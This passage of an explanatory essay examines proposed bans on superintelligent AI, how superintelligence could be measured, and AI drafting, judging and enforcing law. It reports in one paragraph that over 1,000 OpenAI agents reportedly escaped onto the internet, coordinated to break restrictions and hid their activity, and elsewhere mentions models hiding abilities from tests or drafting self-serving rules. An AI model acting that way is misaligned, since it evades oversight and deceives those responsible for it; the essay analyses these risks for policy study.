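- *Skills*, which are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction.
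- *Accelerants*, chiefly automated AI research.

Anyone who intentionally works to develop superintelligence, or recklessly risks doing so, would commit a crime. Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If a project did improve such a skill, the court would presume a substantial risk, then ask whether a reasonable person with the same expertise would have gone ahead. Someone charged with the intentional offence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or followed a voluntary safety code.

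New frontier models tend to be better at hacking than the models they replace, so developers would face this presumption with almost every release. A firm that sells AI for testing banks' computer security would have the same problem. Because the draft also counts skill at acquiring money, it might even cover later versions of Luna, the agent that runs a shop and hires staff. The draft would therefore restrict a lot of AI that nobody calls superintelligent.

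The draft also has a gap in its definition of automated AI research. Research counts as automated only if no person specified or approved its aims and methods before each material stage. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for the precursor skills, but not for automated research. A company could therefore avoid the definition by paying somebody to approve every stage without reading the plans, much as Solum's human trustee signed papers.

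Individuals could go to prison for life for building superintelligence or conducting automated AI research. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined up to £2 billion, plus up to £2.7 million for each day the offence continues. Employees who contribute would also be guilty unless they could show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Courts would have to order the forfeiture of the models, data, code and hardware, and normally their destruction.

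The draft covers how to prove a breach more thoroughly than most discussions of a ban. Inspectors could test a model on the developer's premises and keep the tests secret, so the developer could not train the next model to pass them. Whistleblowers would get immunity if they had acted in good faith and tried to prevent the breach. The Home Secretary could order a halt for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

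The UK government has said a bill to ban superintelligent AI is not the right approach, but it is considering narrower measures against national-security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. The Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to use a House of Commons debate on 26 October to call for restrictions on advanced AI and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

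The bill has not become law, and bills from individual MPs very rarely do. Sobel argues that the bill would at least make the government face the threat, and he wants Britain to take up AI regulation when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

### Three hard cases

A model that outdoes every mathematician but is mediocre at other work does not seem to beat people in "most domains", though that depends on how officials count. If they list ten domains, including mathematics, the model beats people in one of the ten. If they split mathematics into twelve branches, it beats people in 12 of 21, a majority. Under the British definition, officials would instead ask what the model could do with its mathematics. It might qualify if it could break the encryption that protects military communications. The British approach seems better, because a talent for pure geometry does not make a model dangerous.

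A group of ordinary models might be superhuman together. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, over 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by themselves in July, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) adds that the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

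A large group of AI agents might be able to overwhelm the police even if no single agent could. To apply a ban on superintelligent systems, a prosecutor would have to argue that the group was one "system". A compute threshold would not help, because it counts the operations used to train a model, and running a million copies adds none. If a thousand customers had each connected a few agents, perhaps nobody built the group. Drafters could partly solve these problems by treating models that exchange information to pursue a common goal as one system, and by making it an offence to run such a group above a certain size.

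Other abilities may appear only after release. For example, a model might pass every test in March and become dangerous in June, when its users give it new tools. The American summary would have covered a system that somebody could "easily" modify, but what is easy for a specialist may be impossible for most customers. Under the British draft, the developer would be guilty only if it took a risk that a reasonable developer would not have taken, and the users only if they intentionally operated superintelligence, so possibly nobody would be guilty. That is the right result in a criminal trial, since nobody should go to prison for life over something they couldn't have foreseen, but it leaves the forbidden system running. A ban therefore needs a power to stop a system without proving anyone's guilt, like the Home Secretary's emergency order. Such an order works if the developer runs the model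 on its own servers, but does little if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights.

### What officials could measure

| Yardstick | When officials would know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Says little about what the model can do |
| Task tests | After training, or at checkpoints during it | Developers can train for the tests, and models may hide abilities |
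| Outcomes, such as defeating the police | Possibly not until it happens | The proof may be the disaster itself |

Proposals disagree about the compute threshold. Sanders and Casar set it at 10^25 operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, sets it at 10^26, according to Congress Docket. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 passed the lower threshold in 2023, and few people would call GPT-4 superintelligent. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for inspection or a pause but a poor definition of superintelligence.

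Definitions based on outcomes come closest to what people fear. Sobel had earlier supported ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Because of the word "and", a system that could do only the first two would not have counted.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as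 the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model processes a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the words that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, suppose a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

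Perplexity has advantages for a regulator because it is a single number, takes little computation, and tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

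That last objection is serious because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it a far better hacker or researcher without making it any better at predicting text. A company close to the limit would have a strong incentive to improve its models this way. It could also game the measure by making a model worse at predicting the particular passages that officials use. Human performance doesn't provide a natural limit either. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did, so AI overtook humans on this measure years ago. Perplexity might be useful alongside compute and secret task tests, but it would be a poor basis for prison sentences.

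### The scholarly case for criminal law

Some years before these bills, Magata (2021), in *Arrival of Singularity and Role of Criminal Law*, argued that legislators should make some AI research a crime. Magata, a law professor at Chuo University in Tokyo, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence beyond human control could destroy or enslave humanity, and nobody could repair that harm.
2. Punishing people after such a harm would be pointless.
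3. Existing crimes come too late or do not fit. Most require harm, attempts require a specific danger, and preparing a crime requires an intention that well-meaning researchers lack.
4. Voluntary guidelines are too weak, because researchers compete with one another.
5. So legislators need new crimes that apply before AI reaches human level.

These crimes would protect what Magata calls the "autonomous existence of humankind", an interest that criminal law does not yet recognise. He accepts that they would have to be proportionate, which means that punishment must be suited to its purpose and necessary, and its benefits must justify the harm it does. Suitability is the difficult part, because legislators would have to show with considerable certainty how a particular kind of research leads to disaster.

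If they can't, Magata asks whether the size of the possible harm might justify an exception to proportionality, but he doesn't answer. Such an exception would allow the state to imprison people over a tiny chance of enormous harm. It seems safer to forbid conduct whose risk people can already explain, such as letting an AI rewrite its own training without supervision.

He also suggests punishing omissions, such as failing to build in a safety system or a program that prevents hostility towards humans. Researchers would at least know they had to act, but nobody has established which safety systems are adequate. The British draft tries to solve this by requiring ministers to prescribe the precautions, explain the threat each is meant to reduce, and review their reasoning at least every six months. Magata sees a conflict between two principles of sentencing. If punishment should match the wrong,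 a remote danger deserves a light sentence, but if it should deter, as both bills clearly favour, the possible loss of humanity justifies a heavy one.

Magata worries that a ban would drive research underground, so he would punish researchers who failed to file compulsory reports. He also thinks the rules must apply worldwide, drawing on J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel, who asked in the *Canadian Journal of Law & Technology* in 2016 whether international law had a role to play in the development of superintelligence. Magata cites them in support of regulating research into human-level AI, and also on building safeguards into systems in advance.

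### What made earlier bans verifiable

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, specialised plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure this material and check whether any is missing. Even so, Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme until 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

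The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The equipment that grows germs for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small laboratory is enough. The treaty therefore distinguishes a weapon from a medicine largely by its purpose, which inspectors could not see. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

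Human cloning was simpler to define than superintelligence. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. A doctor knows whether she is doing that, and a genetic test can show whether a child is a genetic copy of someone else. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. But no army wanted clones and few companies could have profited from them, so most people had little reason to break the rules.

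Advanced AI has some features of each. Chips resemble uranium, since only a few factories make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Trained models are more like germs, because people can copy them and use them for good or ill. Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips that a given ability requires, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb stays roughly constant. Unlike cloning, superintelligence could bring enormous profits and military power. Inspectors enforcing a treaty could probably verify that nobody was carrying out very large training runs, at least for some years, but they would struggle to verify what anyone's AI could do.

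### What governments and companies have promised

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a petition organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable (quoted in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*). More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of 2025, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The prohibition could be lifted once these conditions were met, unlike the permanent ban in the American bill. The signatories did not have to agree on a legal definition, which made it easier for people with very different politics to sign.

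Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. But the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could apparently build superintelligence without breaking it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

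On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). He cannot oblige them to do so. Both ban bills would order their governments to seek an international agreement, but a legislature cannot make other countries agree. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

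### Objections and replies

American courts strike down criminal laws if ordinary people cannot tell what they forbid. A ban on AI that beats people in "most domains" could be challenged as too vague. A defendant could quote Britain's technology minister, who told Parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, though he thought people must take the possibility seriously (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

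Supporters of a ban can reply that criminal law already uses loose words such as "reckless". A better reply is to define the crime precisely, for example as training a model with more than a stated amount of compute without a licence. The broad definition of superintelligence would then only guide the officials who issue licences and adjust the threshold. Developers would know what was prohibited, although the law would inevitably cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

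Developers might also move abroad. Under ControlAI's draft, a London company that designed a model at home and trained it in Iceland would still commit an offence, because a substantial part of the technical work took place in Britain, but it would not if the whole team moved to Iceland too. An American ban would be harder to escape, since many of the leading companies are in the United States and the bill would add export controls. Casar has acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement, but he replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but a foreign rival could still carry on unless a treaty or enough control over the supply of chips prevented it.

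A ban would also deprive people of some of AI's benefits. Casar says that he is excited about medical breakthroughs and that his bill would not pause all AI. It would not stop work on small, specialised systems, but it would stop developers from improving general models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which many medical tools rely on. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, called for "a more measured approach". The loss of benefits is a much weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence alone, provided that officials could tell which systems count as superintelligence.

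Finally, a system of charters could concentrate power in a few licensed companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned. Supporters of a ban can answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than any licence, since whoever controlled it might no longer need soldiers or officials to cooperate. This answer justifies forbidding superintelligence, but not a years-long pause on ordinary models while a few companies keep selling the ones they already have. The British draft also applies its prohibitions to the Crown, so ministers and the armed forces could not lawfully build the systems it bans. Enforcing that would be difficult, because the Home Secretary would be responsible for inspecting the government's own secret laboratories.

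## Law made and enforced by superhuman AI

Humans wrote the bills to ban superintelligence, and human officials would enforce them. A government could instead have AI write and enforce its laws, and some governments have already tried using AI to draft them.

In 2023, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He revealed how he had drafted it only after the council had passed it unanimously. The United Arab Emirates announced a plan for AI drafting in April 2025 and expected it to make lawmaking much faster. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation had a similar plan. The department would generally have to publish each draft regulation and consider the public's comments, so people would at least see the text before it took effect.

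Surveys suggest that most American federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. The American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes privately, has developed an AI-driven platform. Other judges are wary. In a decision covered by LegalTech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges AI Use* (2026), Judge Edith Jones quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

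### The legal singularity

The most ambitious prediction about AI and lawmaking, the "legal singularity", doesn't depend on superintelligence. The Canadian law professor Benjamin Alarie argued in *The Path of the Law* (2016) that more data and better machine learning would lead to it, and he and Abdi Aidid developed the idea in *The Legal Singularity* (2023). They forecast "functional completeness", meaning that "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution" (quoted in Alschner, 2023, *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*).

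The law often requires a driver to take reasonable care, and she may learn what that meant only when a court rules on her accident. Aidid and Alarie expect "microdirectives" to replace such vague standards. For example, her dashboard might show that her current speed limit on this road is 43 miles an hour, based on the rain and her two years of driving experience.

A legal singularity would make forecasts of how courts will rule perfect, whereas a technological singularity would make human forecasts useless and might let machines escape human control. According to University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, Alarie describes the legal singularity as an ongoing process of improvement rather than a destination. A technological singularity might prevent a legal one, because software learns to predict rulings from past cases, which would be a poor guide if superhuman AI transformed society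 within a few years.

As evidence that the legal singularity is feasible, Aidid and Alarie offer their own models, which predict rulings under one doctrine of American tax law with more than 90% accuracy. That is impressive, but it is a long way from completeness. If a company had 20 unrelated questions and each answer had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 were right would be about 12%. Alschner adds that such algorithms only ever produce probabilities, as a good lawyer does, whereas the book promises certainty. (Alarie also has a commercial interest in legal prediction, since he co-founded a company that sells it.)

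A legislature could create certainty by making the software's prediction legally binding. The prediction would then never be wrong, but only because no court could rule differently.

### What perfect prediction would leave out

Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, accepts that perfect prediction may be possible but argues that it would undermine the rule of law. He distinguishes two reasons for wanting predictable law. One, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, is that it lets people plan. The other, which he traces to John Locke, is that governments find it harder to act arbitrarily when they have to announce and justify their rules. Suppose tax software correctly predicts that a shopkeeper will owe £4,312, but nobody can explain why. She can plan for the bill, but she can't tell whether the government is treating her unfairly.

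Weber also argues that law should apply to everyone as members of one community. Software that treats each person as a unique collection of data might make the idea of universal rights unintelligible.

According to *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), Aidid and Alarie argue in their book that most people cannot find or understand the law now, so the predictability Weber defends has never existed. They also point out that the law already treats people differently, as in taxation. Both observations are true, but they don't fully answer Weber. The shopkeeper may not understand today's tax code, but her accountant can read it and a court can hear her appeal. A higher tax rate for high earners applies to anyone who earns that much, whereas a microdirective might apply to one person.

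Another objection is that law cannot be reduced to computation. Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, argue that law is a social institution whose decisions must remain open to moral challenge. They quote the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's warning against mistaking "the mathematical simulation of legal judgment for legal judgment itself". They also argue that judges extend old concepts to new facts. The first court to decide whether a driver who finds work through an app is an employee had no earlier app cases to learn from, and its ruling changed what "employee" meant.

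Aidid and Alarie answer that computational law, like lawyers, works from established rules and facts. They accuse their critics of defending a complexity that suits lawyers and harms clients. This is a fair complaint about the cost of justice, but it doesn't address the app driver's case, where the dispute was about what the established rule meant.

Markou cites Reuben Binns's point that one new judgment can overturn a hundred old ones, but adding one case to a large data set barely changes a statistical model. This is a problem for software that learns only from past outcomes. It matters less for language models, which can read the new judgment before they answer.

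Markou (2026) would reject a system that continuously issued and updated commands, even if it worked. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he treats law as a continuing process in which each decision responds to earlier ones and people can contest and revise the rules. This takes time, and he calls the delays "structured friction". The system would keep law's vocabulary but abandon this process. He also argues that it would not eliminate discretion, but would shift it away from officials and judges towards the people who chose the data, categories and thresholds.

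Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of Markou's examples, shows how much such choices matter, although it used no advanced AI. To find people who had claimed too much in benefits, the government spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation showed her earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, so she appeared to owe money. Whoever decided to average the figures in effect decided thousands of cases without anyone hearing from the people involved.

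Markou concludes that the legal singularity would be "no longer law". This conclusion depends on Luhmann's account of law, and someone who has waited four years for a hearing might prefer a quick and accurate answer even if it didn't count as law. The claim about discretion is stronger because it would hold under any definition of law.

### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Fuller derived eight requirements from these failures and argued that a system which completely failed any one of them would not be a legal system. Suppose a city lets an AI write its traffic rules and revise them every minute.

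| Requirement | How the AI's rules could fail it | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| General | Each driver gets her own rule | One published formula could set everybody's limit |
| Public | A rule changes before anyone has read it | Cars could tell drivers which rules affect them |
| Prospective | The limit drops just as a driver passes the camera | Exact records could show which rule applied when |
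| Clear | Only another AI can follow the wording | The AI could explain each rule in plain words |
| Consistent | Separate agents issue rules that clash | An agent could check each rule against all the others |
| Possible to obey | Drivers would have to react faster than people can | The AI could try out rules on simulated drivers |
| Stable | The city has 1,440 versions of its rules in a day | AI helps little unless someone limits the changes |
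| Applied as announced | The enforcing AI follows its own reading | It would not take bribes or do friends favours |

Consistency is the most likely to improve, as Kolt also suggests, because no human drafter can compare a new rule with every existing one. Official action might also match the published rules more closely than it does now, if the AI reliably followed them. Clarity could improve or worsen. An AI might explain a rule to each driver in her own language, but the explanation would help her only if it was accurate, and she might be unable to check.

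Kolt is most worried about stability, clarity, and people's ability to comply. An AI could set a standard of care that required a driver to watch for more dangers than any human could keep in mind. He also argues that rules which adapt in real time would be neither general nor public, and would amount to arbitrary power rather than law. But this isn't true of all adaptive rules. If a city published a formula that lowered every new driver's speed limit by ten miles an hour in the rain, the rule would be general and public even though the limit kept changing.

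Most of the failures in the table come from speed rather than intelligence. A legislature could let an AI draft rules at any speed but allow them to take effect only twice a year, after people had debated them. The city would lose instant adjustment but keep the consistency checks and the plain explanations.

### A few models behind many decisions

Because Kolt expects most agents to run on a few underlying models, he warns of a "legal monoculture". An agent drafting a statute might write an ambiguous sentence without noticing, and an agent judging cases might miss the ambiguity too if it runs on the same model.

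Appeals would also correct fewer mistakes. Suppose a trial judge gets 5% of cases wrong, every loser appeals, and a second judge independently misses 5% of the mistakes. Only 0.25% of cases would then end with the wrong result. If one model decides both the trial and the appeal, it may repeat nearly all its mistakes, leaving the figure close to 5%. Markou calls such an appeal a "loop" and proposes a right to review by a different system run by a different body. That would help only if the second system had different weaknesses, which is hard to guarantee when a few companies train the best models on much the same text.

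Those companies would also gain influence over the law. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects that private interests shape language models. If thousands of judges asked the same model what a word in a statute meant, its developer could change the answer in all their courts by retraining the model, perhaps without intending to.

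An AI might also write the rules that govern AI. Kolt imagines an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations because it wants to trade online. His real example is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which lists "several Claude models" as authors alongside five employees and says the models often supplied first drafts. The constitution is a company document rather than a law, and Anthropic's staff decided what went into it. But an AI that helped draft a statute on off-switches would have a conflict of interest, if it had interests of its own. Companies often help write the regulations they must follow. Legislators can sometimes spot the self-serving clauses, but they would be less likely to spot those written by a much better drafter.

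### Perfect enforcement

Police and inspectors detect only a fraction of offences, and legislators set penalties with that in mind. Suppose a city catches one in twenty illegal parkers and fines those it catches £100. An offence then costs the driver £5 on average. If AI watched every street and caught everyone, each offence would cost £100, so the punishment would in effect be twenty times harsher without any change in the law.

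"Perfect enforcement" means that the authorities discover and penalise every breach, however minor. It would have benefits. The authorities would catch employers who illegally underpay their staff, who now often get away with it, and the police would have less freedom to stop only the drivers they dislike. A legislature could also cut the parking fine to £5 and deter people about as well as before, because every offender would be fined.

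Kolt worries most that people could no longer resist unjust laws. In the American South, Black passengers challenged segregation by sitting in seats reserved for white people. Their arrests drew public attention and gave lawyers something to contest in court. AI that detected every such act might lead to more test cases. But if AI prevented the act, for example by keeping the bus doors closed to a passenger who was likely to break the rule, there would be no arrest and no trial. Kolt also fears that people who challenge a law could be penalized before they could make their case.

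Whoever controlled the enforcing agents would hold unusual power. Kolt suggests that a developer could direct its agents to overlook breaches that helped its business, and that an authoritarian government could use them to silence critics. If people lost control of the agents, the agents might enforce the law in ways that nobody had chosen.

Markou would keep detection, decision and enforcement separate and require a period for review before any penalty. An AI camera could report the illegal parker, but a person would have to decide on the fine. That could work for serious offences, but officials would not have time to review millions of minor ones. Legislators would probably have to repeal some offences or accept that officials would approve most fines without reading the cases.

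### Experiments with AI judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 American federal judges and a group of law students. Participants decided an appeal in an international war-crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent was legally relevant.

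The judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant and gave little weight to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students had done, and Posner and Saran could not make it behave more like the judges by changing its instructions. Lawyers call the model's approach "formalism" and the judges' approach "realism". Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the judges' results are less certain than the model's.

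In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested judges and AI models on a drier question, which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. Sympathy did not sway the judges this time, but they again paid little attention to the law. According to the University of Chicago's account of Posner's lecture, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models made none.

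Jonathan Choi found much less consistency. He had a machine reword each of five legal questions 2,000 times and found that models' answers depended on the wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes his study and reports a further test, with tightly controlled changes of wording that kept the meaning the same. The models' answers were unstable in that test too.

The results are compatible because the tasks differed. Posner and Saran gave the models a whole case with a rule to follow, while Choi asked them what disputed language meant, which no clear rule settled. An AI judge might therefore be reliable in easy cases but erratic in hard ones, where a judge is most needed.

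Lawyers could exploit this instability. Suppose a model rejects a claim under 90% of possible wordings. If the claimant's lawyer can test 20 unrelated wordings in private and submit whichever works best, she has an 88% chance of finding one that wins. A court could prevent this by writing the question itself, or by asking it in hundreds of ways and taking the majority answer.

Comparisons with real rulings are also discouraging. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text in eight federal appeals was ambiguous, and it disagreed with the court half the time. Random guessing would do as well on average, although eight cases are very few and the court may sometimes have been wrong. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Developers have since released much stronger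 models than GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so these studies are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how well current models would judge cases.

Posner doubts that formalism is a strength. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his lecture. He thinks AI learns the "official story" from published opinions, which give the legal reasons for a decision but may leave out what actually influenced the judge. The war-crimes experiment supports him, because the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character. But sympathy was legally irrelevant in that case, and a victim might well prefer a formalist judge. A realist judge is more valuable when a rule produces a cruel result its authors never imagined.

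### Would law still need human authors?

Suppose that later models did judge and draft better than people. The case for letting them make law would run like this:

1. Whoever produces the best decisions should make the law.
2. Superhuman AI would produce better decisions than people.
3. People could confirm that the decisions were better.
4. So law would not need human authors.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that people should evaluate the result of an AI's reasoning and not the process. In his view, if a system reliably writes opinions that people consider sound, they should accept it as a judge.

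Volokh proposed evaluating AI judges with a "Modified John Henry Test", named after a folk hero who raced a steam drill. An AI and perhaps ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if its opinions are at least as persuasive as the average judge's. It need not match the best judges, because most litigants don't get them. Volokh would first use AI to draft opinions for judges, then make it a judge if human judges consistently found its drafts persuasive.

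The test is sensible for an AI of roughly human ability, but it could fail for a superhuman one. Volokh's AI judge would write the most persuasive argument for each side and then choose the more persuasive of the two. A sufficiently skilled writer might convince the expert panel of either result, which would show skill in persuasion rather than good judgement. Comparing the best arguments for both sides would help the panel if true conclusions were easier to defend, but nobody has shown that they are when the writer is far more capable than the reader.

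Frank Pasquale rejects the first premise in "A Rule of Persons, Not Machines" (2019), arguing that people are entitled to an explanation from a responsible person, in language they can understand and dispute. When a tenant loses her home, somebody should have to justify the decision to her, even if it is correct, and answer for it if it is wrong. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi similarly argues that even a perfect forecast of a good judge's ruling would be undesirable, because the AI would have reached it through correlations such as patterns of syntax.

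Volokh can reply to Ebrahimi Afrouzi that nobody inspects a human judge's neurons either. Pasquale's argument is harder to answer, because it concerns who is accountable, not how the decision was made. But if AI rulings were more accurate, insisting on human judges would mean that some tenants lost their homes through mistakes an AI would have avoided. A government could offer a quick AI ruling first, then a human hearing for anyone who wanted one. This would respect Pasquale's principle only if the human judge was willing to overrule the AI.

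The first premise is weakest for legislation. Whether a fuel tax should rise depends partly on facts, such as how much less people would drive, and an AI could estimate those better than a minister. It also depends on how much rural drivers should pay for cleaner air in cities. Voters disagree about that, and better forecasts won't resolve the disagreement. They accept laws they dislike partly because they can vote out the politicians who passed them, and they couldn't vote out an AI. Coan and Surden (2025) add that the apparent neutrality of AI's legal analysis can hide value judgements from the officials who rely on it. So there is a good case for having AI draft laws and predict their effects, but a much weaker one for letting it decide what those laws should achieve.

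### Legal disempowerment

People could give up the power to make law without ever deciding to. Kolt calls the danger "legal disempowerment", which means that humans lose the ability to understand, use and shape the legal system. He draws on Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who warn that law could become incomprehensible to humans. It might happen through a series of reasonable steps:

1. Officials use AI to draft laws because it saves time.
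2. Drafting becomes cheap, so laws become longer and more detailed.
3. Citizens, companies and judges need AI to read them.
4. Legislators need AI to tell them what an amendment would do.
5. People still vote on each law, but they can no longer judge the advice they receive.

Suppose an AI drafting office produces 10,000 pages a day. A legislator reading 40 pages an hour for eight hours would finish 320, so reading one day's output would take more than 31 legislators a full day and leave them no time to debate it.

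Aidid and Alarie hope for the reverse, "universal legal literacy", because anyone could ask a machine what the law requires. But Deakin and Markou quote Alarie's 2016 description of a legal system "beyond the complete understanding of any person". Both could come true, and everyone might then know what to do without knowing why or being able to argue for a change.

Defenders of AI lawmaking can reply that no single person understands the whole of today's tax law either. That is true, but some human expert understands each part, other experts can check her work, and a client can sue her for bad advice. To keep that protection, a legislature could require that people be able to explain every rule before it goes to a vote. This would rule out some useful laws that are too complex for any human to explain, and the loss would grow as AI improved.

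Kolt also argues that legal alignment no longer guarantees that humans are in charge if AI writes the laws it is trained to obey. He suggests that humans and AI may end up shaping the law together, and he wants researchers to work on preserving human agency as well as on getting AI to obey the law.

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November (*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions over and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains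 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. None of the three executives publicly defended giving AI the power to govern, so the open disagreement was mostly about what Anthropic's staff believed.

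Amodei's distinction is clear for cars but less clear for courts. An AI that decides one parking appeal has completed a task. If it decided every appeal, and its rulings became precedents for later cases, it would be making law, even if no legislature had authorized it to.
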